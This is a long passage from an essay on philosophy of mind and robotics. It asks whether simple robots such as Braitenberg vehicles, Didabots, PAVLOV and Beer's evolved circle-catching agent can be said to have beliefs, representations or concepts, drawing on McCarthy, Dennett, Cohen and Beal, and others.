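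The names fit the vehicles' behaviour only loosely. If a lamp stands directly in front of vehicle 2a, both sensors read the same, so both wheels speed up equally and the "coward" drives into the lamp. These vehicles also get stuck in corners easily, according to teaching notes from the University of Sussex. People also disagree about which name fits. Braitenberg said that vehicle 2b dislikes lights. *Learning Computing with Robots*, a programming course that has students build the vehicles, describes 2b as always turning and moving towards the light, which could equally be called affection. Wyeth (1998), in *Training a Vision Guided Mobile Robot*, labels 2b's wiring "hate" and 3b's wiring "curiosity".

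The programming course also includes a robot called Timid, which has a single light sensor pointing upwards. It drives straight ahead in the light and stops in shadow. The course calls Timid a shadow seeker, but the robot cannot turn, so it finds a shadow only if one lies in its path.

### Uphill analysis and downhill invention

Braitenberg concluded that it is much harder to figure out how a machine works inside by watching it than to build a machine that behaves the same way. He called this the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention.

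Walter had worked out a small version of this problem before he built the tortoises. Imagine a creature with two nerve cells, A and B, which produce behaviours a and b. The cells could be related in seven ways:

- neither is active
- only A is active
- only B is active
- both are active independently
- A drives B
- B drives A
- each drives the other

Walter held that an observer could identify the first four by watching, but would have to operate on the creature to identify the three in which one cell drives another. If behaviour b appears, the observer may have to cut the connection from A to B to find out whether B was active by itself or A was driving it.

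Inferring the mechanism from the behaviour is fairly easy with Braitenberg's four vehicles, but only because the observer knows there are four candidates. Vehicles 2a and 3b both turn away from a lamp on one side, but 2a speeds up near it and 3b slows down, so timing them would tell them apart. Braitenberg's vehicle 4a has motors that speed up with more light until a certain point and slow down beyond it. It may drive towards a lamp, turn away when the light gets too strong, circle back and do the same again. A tortoise near a bright lamp does something similar with one rotating photocell and two relays. An observer who saw only the tortoise's track, and had never thought of a rotating photocell, could be satisfied with an explanation based on a pair of fixed sensors.

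Building such a machine therefore provides a possible explanation of an animal's behaviour but does not confirm it. Smart (2020), in *Planet Braitenberg*, quotes Mirolli and Parisi as saying that the principles in the artificial system may be the ones at work in nature, but that this is by no means certain.

Knowing the wiring also doesn't always mean knowing what the machine will do. Walter designed the tortoise and was still surprised by what it did at the mirror. According to the Sussex notes, running a vehicle with curved responses, like those of vehicle 4a, may be the only way to find out what it will do. So even a builder has some reason to want another way of describing the machine.

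### What people ascribe to shapes and robots

People also describe things much simpler than Walter's tortoises in mental terms. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel studied how people describe small geometrical shapes moving about on a flat surface, and they argued that people ascribe beliefs and desires to the shapes. The shapes had no sensors, motors or wiring, so the descriptions came from the movement and the viewers. How easily someone sees a machine as frightened or loving is therefore very poor evidence about what is inside it.

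Researchers have mostly studied when people attribute mental states to robots. Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, argues that they should also study what people mean by these attributions. A common method, which Marchesi and colleagues used in 2019, is a questionnaire in which participants choose between statements about a robot. Researchers have called what they measure mind perception, theory of mind, anthropomorphism and several other names. Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke reviewed this work, concluded that all these terms refer to the same phenomenon, and recommended calling it attribution. Datteri objects that hardly anyone has said what counts as attributing a belief to a robot. It can't just be ticking a box on a questionnaire, since people can attribute a belief without saying so.

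Suppose four people watch vehicle 3a and all tick "it wants to be near the lamp" on the questionnaire, which gives them the same score. A child thinks that it really does. An engineer thinks that two wires that slow the motors make the statement true. A third person is treating the vehicle as a character in a story. The fourth has no view about whether it wants anything, but finds the sentence useful for guessing where it will go. Datteri calls these positions realism, reductionism, fictionalism and instrumentalism.

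Thellman and Ziemke have suggested that the differences may not matter for prediction. They knew of no evidence that people predict a robot's behaviour better or worse depending on whether they think its mental states are real. Datteri replies that this lack of evidence is a reason to investigate. He also doubts that ascription and belief are as distinct as researchers tend to assume, because on a plausible reading, ascribing a mental state to a robot involves believing something about the robot.

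Deciding which of the four people is right requires an account of when an ascription is justified. Better questionnaires would establish only what they believe, and a vote among a thousand watchers wouldn't settle who is right either.

### McCarthy's case for ascribing beliefs to machines

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy gave a generous account of when a machine can be said to have beliefs or wants. He called such an ascription *legitimate* if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* if it helps someone understand how the machine is built, predict its behaviour, or repair it. He thought that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. He proposed ascribing mental qualities one at a time, and rejected the objection that a machine has none unless it also does something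 more.

McCarthy considered the hardest case for his view, a program for which someone has the complete listing. Its behaviour follows from the listing, so it is fair to ask what talk of beliefs could add. He gave six reasons for using it anyway:

- The listing doesn't reveal what state the program is in right now, and "it believes the flight is full" may be the easiest way to express what an outsider can find out.
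- A full simulation of the program and its surroundings might run a billion times too slowly, or require facts about the surroundings that nobody has.
- Talk of beliefs may support general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations could establish.
- The beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the code.
- They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, so a programmer can diagnose a fault as a false belief and then look for the part of the code responsible.
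- They may be the best way to describe how one program differs from another.

These are good reasons for an airline reservation system, but they have little force for vehicle 3a, whose complete description is "each sensor slows the motor on its own side". Its state at any moment is two light readings, so nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to it to debug it.

McCarthy's condition for legitimacy is harder to meet than his tone suggests. When we say that a woman likes the light, we mean that she'll sit by the window, open the curtains, mind when the bulb goes, and perhaps pay more for a south-facing flat. When we say it of vehicle 3a, we mean that it turns towards lamps and stops. McCarthy would probably resist this comparison as one more demand that the machine do something further. But if the words are to express the same information in both cases, they have to cover some of that further behaviour,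 and he does not say how much. "Like" is useful shorthand for someone watching vehicle 3a, but its legitimacy is doubtful by his own standard.

### Dennett's patterns

For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, to take the *intentional stance* towards something is to predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Early on, he said that by calling something an intentional system he meant only that ascribing beliefs to it explains and predicts what it does, not that it really has them. Critics asked whether beliefs were then real or just a convenient fiction.

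In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) answered with a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, making five black bars. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "ten rows, ten black, ten white, repeat" takes far fewer. If a little random noise flips some dots, the sender can add a list of exceptions and still save space, but with enough noise the list gets so long that nothing is saved. Dennett's rule is that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He adds that an inexact description, such as "bars with 25 per cent noise", will do for some purposes. He suggests that beliefs are real in this way because describing people as having them picks out a pattern in what they do that makes prediction possible.

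The same test applies to Vehicle 3a. A camera records its position every second for an hour, giving 3,600 positions. Every ten minutes a visitor moves the lamp to a new spot in front of the vehicle, which takes 40 seconds to reach it and then stays there. "It likes the light", together with the lamp's six locations, gives the vehicle's approximate position for all but 240 seconds. That description is much shorter than the list of positions, so there is a real pattern in the record.

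An engineer can also work out the vehicle's 240 seconds of travel from its wiring diagram, its starting position and some facts about its wheels. Adding "it likes the light" doesn't help the engineer predict anything more about this vehicle, though the phrase is quicker to use. The visitor, who has no diagram, can use it to predict where the vehicle will end up. Unlike the diagram, the phrase also applies to machines with quite different insides.

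But the description "it drives to a lamp in front of it and stops" does all of this too, without a mental word, and it is more accurate when the visitor puts the lamp directly behind the vehicle. Hardly any light then reaches the sensors, so both motors run at nearly full speed and the vehicle drives away from the lamp. An observer might expect a creature that liked the light to look round for it. A mental description is more useful than a plain one when the system has several ways of reaching a goal, because the observer can then predict the result without knowing which way the system will use.

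A tortoise comes a little closer to this. If a chair stands between it and a lamp, "it wants to get to the lamp" correctly predicts that it will bump and turn until it gets past the chair, then continue. In another of the long-exposure photographs that Holland examined, Elsie sets off for a distant candle and goes behind a polished fire-screen. It spends some time chasing the reflection of the candle on its own back, and eventually circles the original candle. "It wants the candle" correctly predicts the end of this trip but has to treat the detour as an exception, whereas Elsie's circuit explains both.

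### Does belief then depend on the observer?

If a belief is a pattern that helps someone predict behavior, a machine may seem to have beliefs only relative to whoever is looking. The engineer and the visitor are looking at the same vehicle, but only the visitor has a use for "it likes the light". Dennett attributes a similar view to Richard Rorty, for whom the pattern is only in the eye of the beholder.

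Dennett accepts part of the point. A pattern is by definition something that could be recognised, which ties the notion loosely to observers. What people notice also varies with their senses and training. Chess experts can take in a position from a real game at a glance, but they do much worse when the same pieces are scattered at random. A noisy version of the black bars would look random to almost anyone if it were written out as a string of code. But the bars are still there when nobody spots them, because whether a shorter description exists is a fact about the data. In the same way, the visitor's 3,360 predictable seconds are in the camera's record whether or not the engineer cares about them.

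Robert Nozick had raised a related objection about a being that needs no shortcuts. According to *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, Dennett replied that an alien able to compute every physical cause and effect in the neighbourhood would still miss something real if it never took the intentional stance. If a man had promised to bring home milk, the alien could calculate his path to the corner shop. It would not notice that he would have gone to the petrol station if the shop had been shut, and that this would also have kept his promise. The alien would miss much less with vehicle 3a, because the vehicle has no other way to achieve the same end.

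This answers the charge that the pattern is only in the observer, but it doesn't establish that the pattern is a belief or a desire. Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, objects that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate for Dennett's purposes, and that Dennett avoids discussing exactly how the intentional level relates to the physical one.

"It goes to lights near walls" compresses everything the lamp robot's summing controller did in the training room, so by Dennett's rule it describes a real pattern there. But Dennett calls each of his pictures a window on an indefinitely larger world of data. Once the window includes bright lamps on open floor, the description needs a long list of exceptions.

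The rule also allows rival descriptions. Dennett says that any description shorter than the full list describes a real pattern, so "vehicle 3a likes the light" and "vehicle 3a dislikes the dark" both qualify. They give the same predictions and are nearly the same length. The hardware gives no reason to prefer one either. The light sensors on the programming course's robot read below 50 for a bright light and as high as 3,000 in darkness, and according to the course, one could just as well call them darkness sensors.

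## Robots that gather blocks and robots that learn categories

Pfeifer and Scheier describe small teaching robots called Didabots that drive around an arena scattered with styrofoam cubes. After about 20 minutes, the cubes stand in a few clusters or along the wall. Anyone watching would say that the robots tidy up, but their designers gave them a rule for avoiding obstacles.

Each robot has two infrared sensors, one on either side, and a simple neural network that turns the robot right when something stimulates the left sensor, and left when something stimulates the right one. Neither sensor picks up a cube straight ahead. The clusters form as follows:

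1. A robot that comes across a cube to one side turns away from it.
2. A robot that meets a cube head on gets no signal from either sensor, so it keeps driving and pushes the cube along.
3. When another cube comes within range of a side sensor, the robot turns away and leaves the cube it was pushing nearby.
4. Two cubes together make a bigger obstacle than one, so the next robot pushing a cube is more likely to leave it there.

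If someone moves the sensors to the front, they detect a cube straight ahead, and the robot avoids most cubes instead of pushing them. It no longer makes clusters, although its neural network is the same.

According to Pfeifer and Scheier, the robots contain no representation of cubes, pushing or clusters. The wiring supports this. The sensors respond to the arena wall as well as to cubes, so the side sensors detect only a surface to one side. The robot also has no memory, so one that has just completed a cluster is in the same state as one just switched on. "It gathers cubes" describes a regularity in the robot's behaviour that the robot didn't learn.

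Like Simon's ant, a Didabot produces a complicated result from a simple rule because its surroundings are complicated. Unlike the ant, the Didabots rearrange their surroundings, so what a robot does now depends partly on where the robots pushed the cubes earlier. Swapping the robots would show that they don't rely on memory, though an observer could easily think they do. A new robot in a half-cleared arena would carry on as well as the old one, and the old one would have no advantage among freshly scattered cubes.

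Pfeifer and Scheier apply similar reasoning to human infants, where it is less convincing. Infants who have repeatedly reached for one place tend to keep reaching there, but they stop if an experimenter attaches a weight to their arm or if they are upright rather than sitting. Pfeifer and Scheier conclude that there does not seem to be an internal representation of a decision. The results show that the arm and posture matter, but a heavier arm might also change how an infant carries out a decision, or prompt a new one, and nobody knows the infant's wiring well enough to rule that out.

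### Telling objects apart by moving

The networks that Nolfi trained to tell walls from cylinders mostly failed when they had only a single set of sensor readings to go on. Pfeifer and Scheier explain this with a distinction they take from Clark and Thornton. In some problems the regularity is visible in the data, and in others it appears only after something has transformed the data. Clark and Thornton's own example is small enough to check:

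| First input | Second input | Output | Difference between the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who knows only that the first input is 1 has a one in two chance of guessing the output, and someone who knows only that the second input is 2 has a two in three chance. But the output is 1 exactly when the difference between the inputs is 1, so anyone who works out the difference gets every row right. Pfeifer and Scheier suggest that a robot can sometimes get a similar benefit without calculating anything, by moving in a way that makes the regularity in its readings easier to detect.

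Nolfi's later robots may be an example. He started with 100 random networks, ran each as the controller of a simulated robot, and made randomly altered copies of the 20 that kept the robot near a cylinder longest. After 100 rounds, he tried the results on a real robot. The successful controllers kept the robot moving slightly back and forth and from side to side in front of a cylinder, without ever stopping there. It stayed within a narrow range of distances and angles, which included some positions where the earlier networks had failed. On average, the networks with no layer between sensors and wheels did best. Pfeifer and Scheier take this as a sign that the robots succeeded because of how they moved, though Nolfi pointed out that larger networks are also harder to find with this method. The comparison with the earlier networks is also not quite fair, because those had to identify the object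 from any position, while these robots only had to end up near a cylinder. No single robot learned anything, because the changes came from selection between controllers.

Pfeifer and Scheier's own robot, the same small round model with a gripper added, did learn. Its task was to carry small cylinders (1.5 cm across) to a home base and leave large ones (4 cm across) alone. Each of its eight infrared sensors can give about 1,000 different readings, for roughly 10²⁴ combinations. The readings for the two sizes overlap when the robot approaches head on.

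Three built-in processes run in the robot all the time. They move it forward, turn it away from obstacles, and turn it slightly towards anything at its side. Together, they make it circle any cylinder it comes across, and it has to turn faster on a tighter circle. Suppose the robot is 5.5 cm across and keeps 1 cm away from the cylinder. Its centre then follows a circle with a radius of 4.5 cm around a small cylinder and 5.75 cm around a large one. At the same speed, it turns about 28 per cent faster around the small one. The difference between its wheel speeds therefore indicates the cylinder's size, whichever direction the robot came from.

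Circling also simplified the sensor readings. Pfeifer and Scheier calculated how many independent quantities they needed to account for the variation in six of the sensors. They needed four when they sampled positions at random, as Nolfi had done for his first networks. They needed two when the robot was approaching a cylinder and one when it was circling.

The robot learned when to use its gripper. At first it tried to pick up every cylinder. Each time it succeeded, a learning rule strengthened the sequence of sensor readings and movements that led to the success. The large cylinders were too heavy to lift, so trying to pick them up brought no such reward, and in time the robot stopped trying.

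Pfeifer and Scheier say that the robot has learned to categorise because it reacts differently to similar situations than it did before. In ALCOVE, a computer model of human category learning, learning has instead succeeded when the right "category node" becomes active. An advantage of Pfeifer and Scheier's criterion is that nobody has to label a node, but as worded, a robot with a failing gripper would also meet it. This robot stopped trying to collect the large cylinders but kept collecting the small ones, which is better evidence for ascribing a learned detector to it.

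"Small cylinder" is the experimenters' name for what the robot detects. The reward depended on whether the robot could lift the object, while the sensor readings depended on how tightly the robot had to circle it. A large foam cylinder would test which of these mattered, because the robot could lift it but would have to circle it widely. If the robot drove past it, "thing with a tight circle around it" would describe what it had learned better than "thing I can lift". Pfeifer and Scheier add that if someone moved all the sensors to one side and left the network alone, the robot could no longer tell the cylinders apart. It would still have had a detector before the move, just as a smoke alarm that is now outdoors could detect smoke when it was in the kitchen. What the robot detects depends on where its sensors are as well as on the network's settings.

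The researchers say that they have not solved the problem of representation. They mostly use the word for covariation between an internal state and something outside, which is closer to a detector. They go further in an aside about "self-cognition". The readings become strongly correlated when the robot circles, and they suggest that the robot could in principle pick up these correlations and acquire a notion of its own behaviour. But the researchers calculated the correlations themselves, from recordings. A robot that calculated them would have a detector for steady readings, and it could have that without any notion of what it was doing.

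### Reflexes that come early

The robot that learned to follow walls by treating them as signs of a target belongs to a series called Distributed Adaptive Control, which Verschure, Kröse and Pfeifer started in 1992. Its idea of learning comes from Pavlov's experiments, in which a dog that always hears a bell with its food comes to salivate at the bell alone. In the robot, a collision replaces the food, and a distance-sensor reading replaces the bell.

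In *Distributed Adaptive Control* (Verschure, 1998), collisions activate "aversive" units, which trigger the avoidance reflex, and targets activate "appetitive" units, which trigger the approach reflex. When neither group is active, the robot drives forward. Learning adds connections from the distance sensors to these units and leaves the reflexes in place.

Verschure and Voegtlin (1999), in *A bottom up approach towards the acquisition and expression of sequential representations*, give the condition for a unit to fire. For an aversive unit it is

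w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + c > θ

where each u is the activity of a unit driven by the distance sensor, each w is the strength of its connection, c is the signal from the collision sensor, and θ is a threshold. Suppose that θ is 0.5, a collision makes c equal to 1, and every w starts at 0, so that only a collision can fire the unit. Suppose also that two distance units have an activity of 1 whenever an obstacle is close ahead, and that each collision raises their connections by 0.1. After three collisions both connections are 0.3. The next time the robot nears an obstacle the total is 0.6 before it touches anything, and it turns away early.

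An observer would say that the robot has come to anticipate collisions, which accurately describes when it turns. Verschure and his colleagues say that it has acquired representations of events at its distance sensors, and they call the learned patterns "sensory prototypes". The wiring clearly supports a learned detector for distant obstacles, but it gives less support to the idea that the robot represents a future collision, because the aversive unit fires in the same way whether the robot is about to hit something or has just hit it.

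Under the original learning rule, early associations also often dominated later ones, so a robot that had learned to follow walls might end up circling obstacles. The second version of the controller corrected this with connections from the aversive and appetitive units back to the distance units. When an aversive or appetitive unit is active, these connections produce a prediction of the distance sensors' readings, and learning depends on how far the actual readings differ from the prediction.

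This brings the robot closer to having a representation that can be wrong, because the controller registers a mismatch and changes as a result, which the thermostat's metal strip does not do. But the mismatch is between two patterns of sensor activity. If a paper screen gave the same distance readings as a wall, the readings would match the prediction even though the robot could drive straight through. The controller can detect that its readings are unusual, but this doesn't amount to detecting that there is no obstacle.

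A third version added a short-term record of recent sensory prototypes and the actions that went with them. When the robot found a target, the record was copied to a permanent store. Later, the stored items competed to match what the robot was sensing. The winner triggered its action and briefly made the next item in its sequence more likely to win. Verschure compared this version with the second in a simulated arena with a target in each corner, whose signals the robot could follow at short range. The signals disappeared after 7,000 of the 10,000 time steps. The version with memory found 53 targets and had 73 collisions, compared with 34 targets and 106 collisions for the version without. In the last part of the run, the robot with memory settled into a stable route, while the other wandered all over the arena.

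Verschure and Voegtlin write that "internally generated expectations" influence behaviour at this level of control. They also explain why behaviour alone would be poor evidence for this. Thorndike held that rewards simply stamp in responses, while Hull and others explained animal learning by expectations, and in 1956 Moore showed that observed responses cannot in principle decide between rival models of this kind. An engineer can look for the expectation inside the robot, where the best candidate is the boost that each stored item gives to the next. If switching off the boost made the robot lose its route, that would be a reason to say it had been using an expectation of what comes next.

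None of the versions represents a wall separately from an action. Verschure and Althaus explain that a sensory prototype automatically ties a sensory event to a particular kind of action. The robot can learn "wall, so approach" and "wall, so avoid", but it has no separate part for "wall" that it could connect to a new action. In the AND controller, the engineer could connect the wall unit to a new action.

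What these robots learn also depends on where they go. In *Environmentally mediated synergy between perception and behaviour in mobile robots*, a robot with the same kind of controller behaved in a more structured way as it learned. Its new behaviour changed which sensory events it met, and those events shaped its perceptual learning and stabilised the behaviour. Two robots with identical learning rules could therefore form different prototypes if only one of them started beside a wall.

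### A robot that learned from people's labels

Nobody told the block-gathering robots what a wall was, but *Rapid Concept Learning for Mobile Robots* (Mahadevan, Theocharous and Khaleeli, 1998) describes a robot, PAVLOV, that was taught this from labelled examples. PAVLOV had to find its way around one floor of a university building. The researchers drove it through the corridors while it built small maps of nearby free and occupied space from its sonar. They divided each map into four overlapping parts (front, back, left and right) and labelled each part by hand as "wall", "opening", "door" or "undefined". They then trained a neural network on 872 of these examples.

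The network correctly labelled 322 of 380 new examples, or 85 per cent. The task was difficult because smooth walls can reflect sonar away from the robot, which makes them look like empty space on the map. Mahadevan and colleagues show cases in which the network gave the right labels even though such reflections had removed nearly all the useful information. The network had therefore learned more than to label solid areas of the map as walls.

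In machine learning, "concept learning" often means only learning to sort examples as a teacher does. PAVLOV learned four concepts by that standard, but whether it meets the stricter one depends on how the rest of the robot uses the labels. Its planner keeps a probability for each of the about 1,200 combinations of position and direction the robot might be in, and updates these whenever the network labels what is in front, behind, to the left and to the right. The planner also has a table of how often the network makes each mistake. According to the table, the network outputs "wall" 75 per cent of the time when there is a wall and 20 per cent of the time when there is an opening.

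Suppose the planner gives a 90 per cent probability to the robot being in an open corridor and 10 per cent to its being at a dead end, and the two places differ only in what is straight ahead. The network then reports a wall in front. The corridor now scores 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18 and the dead end 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075, so the probability of the corridor falls only to about 71 per cent. One or two reports of an opening would raise it again.

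PAVLOV therefore uses "wall" to stand for something that may not be there, and it can keep treating a corridor as the most likely place despite a report that contradicts it. This is a better case for representation than any of the robots that learned without labels. The labels can also be recombined to some extent. Any of the four can appear in any of the four directions, which gives 256 combinations, and the planner can use all of them for any route.

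But learning supplied only a small part of this. The researchers programmed the planner, the map of the building and the division into directions, and they say that learning filled in a few missing pieces of a design they had already specified. Training changed only the link from sonar maps to labels. On its own, that link is a learned detector, and it serves as a representation because of the system the researchers built around it.

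The same robot also learned to find a trash can, though saying so overstates what it learned. The researchers used a yellow can and converted each camera image to black and white according to which parts were yellow. From 400 points in the image, a network learned to classify the can as left, right or in front, and as far, near or very near. It might well have classified a yellow raincoat on the floor the same way. Sometimes the network classified the can as both far and near, and the robot picked one of the labels and took another picture. This worked well enough for reaching the can, but someone who understood "far" and "near" would see that both can't be true.

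### Cohen and Beal on semantic illusion

*Natural Semantics for a Mobile Robot* (Cohen and Beal, 1999) would treat PAVLOV's labels as a clear case of people reading their own meanings into a machine. Cohen and Beal object to the view that a system understands its inputs to the extent that it produces the right outputs. On that view, a robot that avoids bumping into walls understands its sensors and its surroundings. People give a program inputs they find meaningful, get back outputs they find meaningful, and conclude that the inputs mean something to the program. Cohen and Beal call this *semantic illusion*. An expert system can take in "stiff neck" and "headache" and return "meningitis", which may help a doctor, although these words mean almost nothing to the system.

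Cohen and Beal object to building machines this way mainly because of the work involved. Only people can check whether such a program's results make sense, so people have to design every operation to keep the symbols consistent with their meanings. Cohen and Beal think this is too much work for anything as rich as ordinary language. They concede that for any particular task, a sufficiently determined engineer could duplicate whatever a machine might learn for itself. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that in conventional programs "all meanings are our meanings". If an engineer could copy the learned contents exactly, the copy would behave the same and have the same internal states. Cohen and Beal would then have to say either that the copy has meanings too or that meaning depends on how a machine came by its states. Some philosophers accept the second answer and hold that learning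 helps determine what a state is for, but Cohen and Beal don't argue for it here.

Their alternative, *natural semantics*, requires a system to acquire and maintain meanings for itself. Suppose a robot plans to reach an object by turning its left wheel one way and its right wheel the other. When it tries this, it spins on the spot. The robot can detect that the plan has failed without being told, by comparing the result with its goal. A Didabot can't do this because it has no goal.

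They tried to build such a system with a wheeled robot called the Pioneer 1. The programmers gave it small routines for moving, turning and opening its gripper, along with a drive to explore things it didn't recognise or try actions it hadn't done recently. It recorded about 40 sensor values ten times a second. Statistical procedures then picked out common sequences in these values and grouped them. Some groups corresponded to events such as bumping into a wall or grasping a cup. The researchers turned some groups into steps for planning, and the robot made a plan for a goal its exploration drive had selected.

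Learning changed the set of groups and the plans that drew on them. This supports saying that the robot learned detectors for kinds of episode. The planning gives some reason to say that it also had representations, since a plan uses a learned pattern when the event is not happening, and the plan can turn out to be wrong. But Cohen and Beal say that the robot "has no concept of wall". It has a pattern for what its sensors do when it drives into a wall, but nothing in that pattern separates the robot from the wall or represents one as acting on the other. Cohen and Beal hoped to fill this gap with a simple perceptual system modelled on that of infants, and with a small set of spatial patterns, such as paths and containment, which the psychologist Jean Mandler had proposed as the basis of human meaning.

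More than twenty years later, Tamosiunaite, Kulvicius and Wörgötter made a similar distinction in *Bootstrapping Concept Formation in Small Neural Networks* (2021). For them, a category is a cluster of similar things, and a concept begins when a system draws a boundary around the cluster and relates it to other concepts. Sorting colours by similarity puts red at one end but doesn't determine where red stops. Their simulated agent starts with reflexes, as Verschure's robots do, and learns groups of units that respond to relations between the things in its artificial world. These groups then replace the reflex in controlling its behaviour. The researchers call them "primordial" concepts and admit that many of their conclusions are speculative. This caution is sensible, because a detector can also respond to a relation.

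It is also hard to say how far the Pioneer's meanings were its own. Cohen and Beal write that the goals were the robot's and not theirs, but they had programmed the drive that selected those goals, much as Verschure had decided that his robot should avoid collisions. In *What are contentful mental states?*, Cohen and Litch (1999) found a related problem when they compared the group's robots with the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of mental content. They argue that the theory depends on a distinction between kinds of representation that nobody can maintain in practice for robots.

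Cohen and Beal nevertheless end by claiming that "wall" means something to their robot, and that people share its understanding to the extent that they have had similar experiences with walls. But the researchers themselves looked at one of the robot's groups of sensor records and named it "bumping into a wall", which is close to the mistake they had warned against. A heavy cupboard would stop the robot just as abruptly. If collisions with cupboards fell into the same group, nothing in the robot's experience would make "wall" a better name for that group than "thing that doesn't move".

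## An evolved agent that tells circles from diamonds

Engineers designed most of the robots described so far, so somebody could say what each part was for. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) analyses a simulated agent whose inner workings nobody designed. An artificial version of natural selection set the agent's connections, and it catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds. Beer could record and change any part of the agent, so it is a good test of whether examining a machine's inner workings is enough to determine what it represents.

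The agent is a disc 30 units across that slides left and right while one object at a time falls towards it. Seven lines of sight, or rays, fan out upwards from it over an angle of 30 degrees. When an object crosses a ray, a sensor gives a signal that is stronger the closer the object is. The circles are 30 units across. The diamonds are squares standing on one corner, with sides of 30 units, so they are about 42 units wide.

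Seven sensory neurons send signals to five interneurons, which all connect to one another and drive two motor neurons. The state s of each neuron changes according to

τ · ds/dt = input − s

where the input is the weighted sum of the signals reaching the neuron, and the time constant τ sets how slowly it responds. If τ is 4 and the input jumps from 0 to 1, the neuron gets to about 0.63 after 4 units of time, by which point the object has fallen another 12 units. What the agent does therefore depends partly on what its rays met a little earlier.

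The selection program scored each candidate network on 24 drops, giving more points for ending up close to a circle or far from a diamond. Seven of Beer's 14 runs produced agents that averaged over 90 per cent. The best agent scored 99.83 per cent on its 24 drops and 97.08 per cent on 10,000 drops from random positions. It can't avoid a diamond that starts exactly overhead, because its body and network are symmetrical, so nothing makes it move to either side. As with Nolfi's robots, no single agent learned anything.

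### Width instead of shape

The agent first moves underneath the object, whatever its shape, and then sweeps back and forth. If the object is a circle, the sweeps get smaller until the agent stops in the circle's path, but the agent eventually makes a large movement away from a diamond. Seven rays give a coarse picture, and Beer thinks the sweeping probably exaggerates the small differences between the shapes.

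To find out which differences mattered, Beer gave the agent circles with some of a diamond's corners added. A corner on either side was enough to make the agent avoid the object, while a corner pointing down at it made very little difference. Since side corners make an object wider, he then varied the widths of lines, wedges, ellipses and other shapes. The agent switched from catching to avoiding at a width of about 33 units, which varied slightly with how far the shape stuck out towards it.

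In *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, a paper for an MIT course, Fitzpatrick found the same cue in an agent he had evolved on Beer's design. The agent avoided a circle as wide as a diamond and caught a diamond as narrow as a circle. He also tried to evolve an agent that could tell the shapes apart when they had the same width, but the best one wasn't very reliable.

"It tells circles from diamonds" is therefore true of these agents in the way that "it goes to lights near walls" was true of the lamp robot in its training room. "It catches narrow things" is a better description, but it has exceptions too. Beer's agent catches many objects about 40 units wide, nearly as wide as the diamonds it avoids.

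### Three levels of explanation

Beer explained this oddity by first treating the agent and the object as one system. Sixteen numbers describe it, 14 for the states of the neurons and two for the object's horizontal and vertical position relative to the agent. He plotted how some of these numbers changed during the 24 drops. Drops from the left formed one bundle of paths and drops from the right another, and the bundles crossed as the agent swept back and forth. With a circle, they crossed three times and then merged at the midline, where the agent stopped. With a wider object, each crossing came earlier in the fall, so the bundles did not merge and the agent ended up to one side. At a width of about 40 they merged again, this time at the third crossing, and the agent caught the object.

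If this was right, even wider diamonds should produce mergers at the second crossing and then at the first. Beer tried diamonds up to 100 units wide. The agent caught some that were between about 48 and 54 units wide, and caught more and more of them as the width increased from about 59 units. If it had been catching narrow things, it would have caught fewer diamonds as they got wider.

The bundles show a pattern but not what produces it, so Beer next studied the agent separately from its surroundings. For each position an object could occupy, he calculated the sideways speed the agent would settle into if the object stayed there. For some positions the agent would move under the object, for others it would move away, and in a central region it would stop. During a real drop, the agent never has time to settle. Its neurons lag behind the changing signals, so it overshoots the midline and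 comes back, which produces the sweeps. The agent discriminated much worse when Beer shortened the interneurons' time constants.

By the time a circle reaches the central region, too little of this lag remains to carry the agent back out. A diamond crosses more rays at the same height, which enlarges the regions where the agent moves away. These regions usually push the agent aside before it can stop.

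Interneurons 9 and 11 produce most of the sweeping, one in each direction. When a circle starts on the agent's right, interneuron 12 becomes active during the last sweep and suppresses interneuron 9, so the sweep ends early. Beer predicted that if he blocked the connection from 12 to 9 just as the circle entered the central region, the agent would continue past the circle and avoid it, and it did.

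### Looking for the moment of decision

The agent might inspect the object, decide what it is, and then act. If so, swapping a circle for a diamond before the decision should change what the agent does, but swapping them afterwards should not.

Beer made such swaps at many points during the fall and found no single point at which the agent became committed to a response. While the agent was first moving under a circle, it was uncommitted. It was largely committed to catching during the first sweep and uncommitted again during later sweeps, except that it was committed each time it reversed direction. Its response became stable only when it was almost complete. Beer concluded that it makes little sense to say the agent decides before it acts.

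The swaps may exaggerate the wavering, since the agent never evolved to handle an object that changes shape in mid-air. But they are still evidence against the idea that the agent decides early and then simply carries out that decision.

Fitzpatrick ran the same test and got a much clearer result. His agent responded to the new shape if it appeared early enough and ignored it otherwise. He then "kicked" single interneurons by slightly changing their activity. Kicking three of the five had little effect at any time. Kicking either of the other two could make the agent treat a diamond as a circle, but only between about steps 50 and 100 of a trial of about 300 steps. Beer's agent shows that a machine can do this task without a moment of decision, but Fitzpatrick's has something quite like one. Someone who only watched the two agents catch circles would have little reason to suspect this difference.

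### Is there a circle detector?

Beer found no evidence of a circle detector or a corner detector in his agent. Each interneuron he analysed closely turns on at several points in a trial, for diamonds as well as circles. When a circle starts on the agent's right, the interneurons turn on in the order 11, 12, 9, 8, 11, 9, 12. Interneuron 12 helps to stop the agent under the circle at the end of this sequence, but it is also active near the beginning, while the agent is still sweeping, so calling it the circle neuron would misdescribe most of what it does.

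Beer also held objects still at various distances. At very close range, the agent moved away from a circle and centred itself under a diamond. This is hard to explain if the agent has a part that registers circles and triggers catching. A state that accompanied every catch would not be specific to circles, because the agent also catches 50-unit diamonds.

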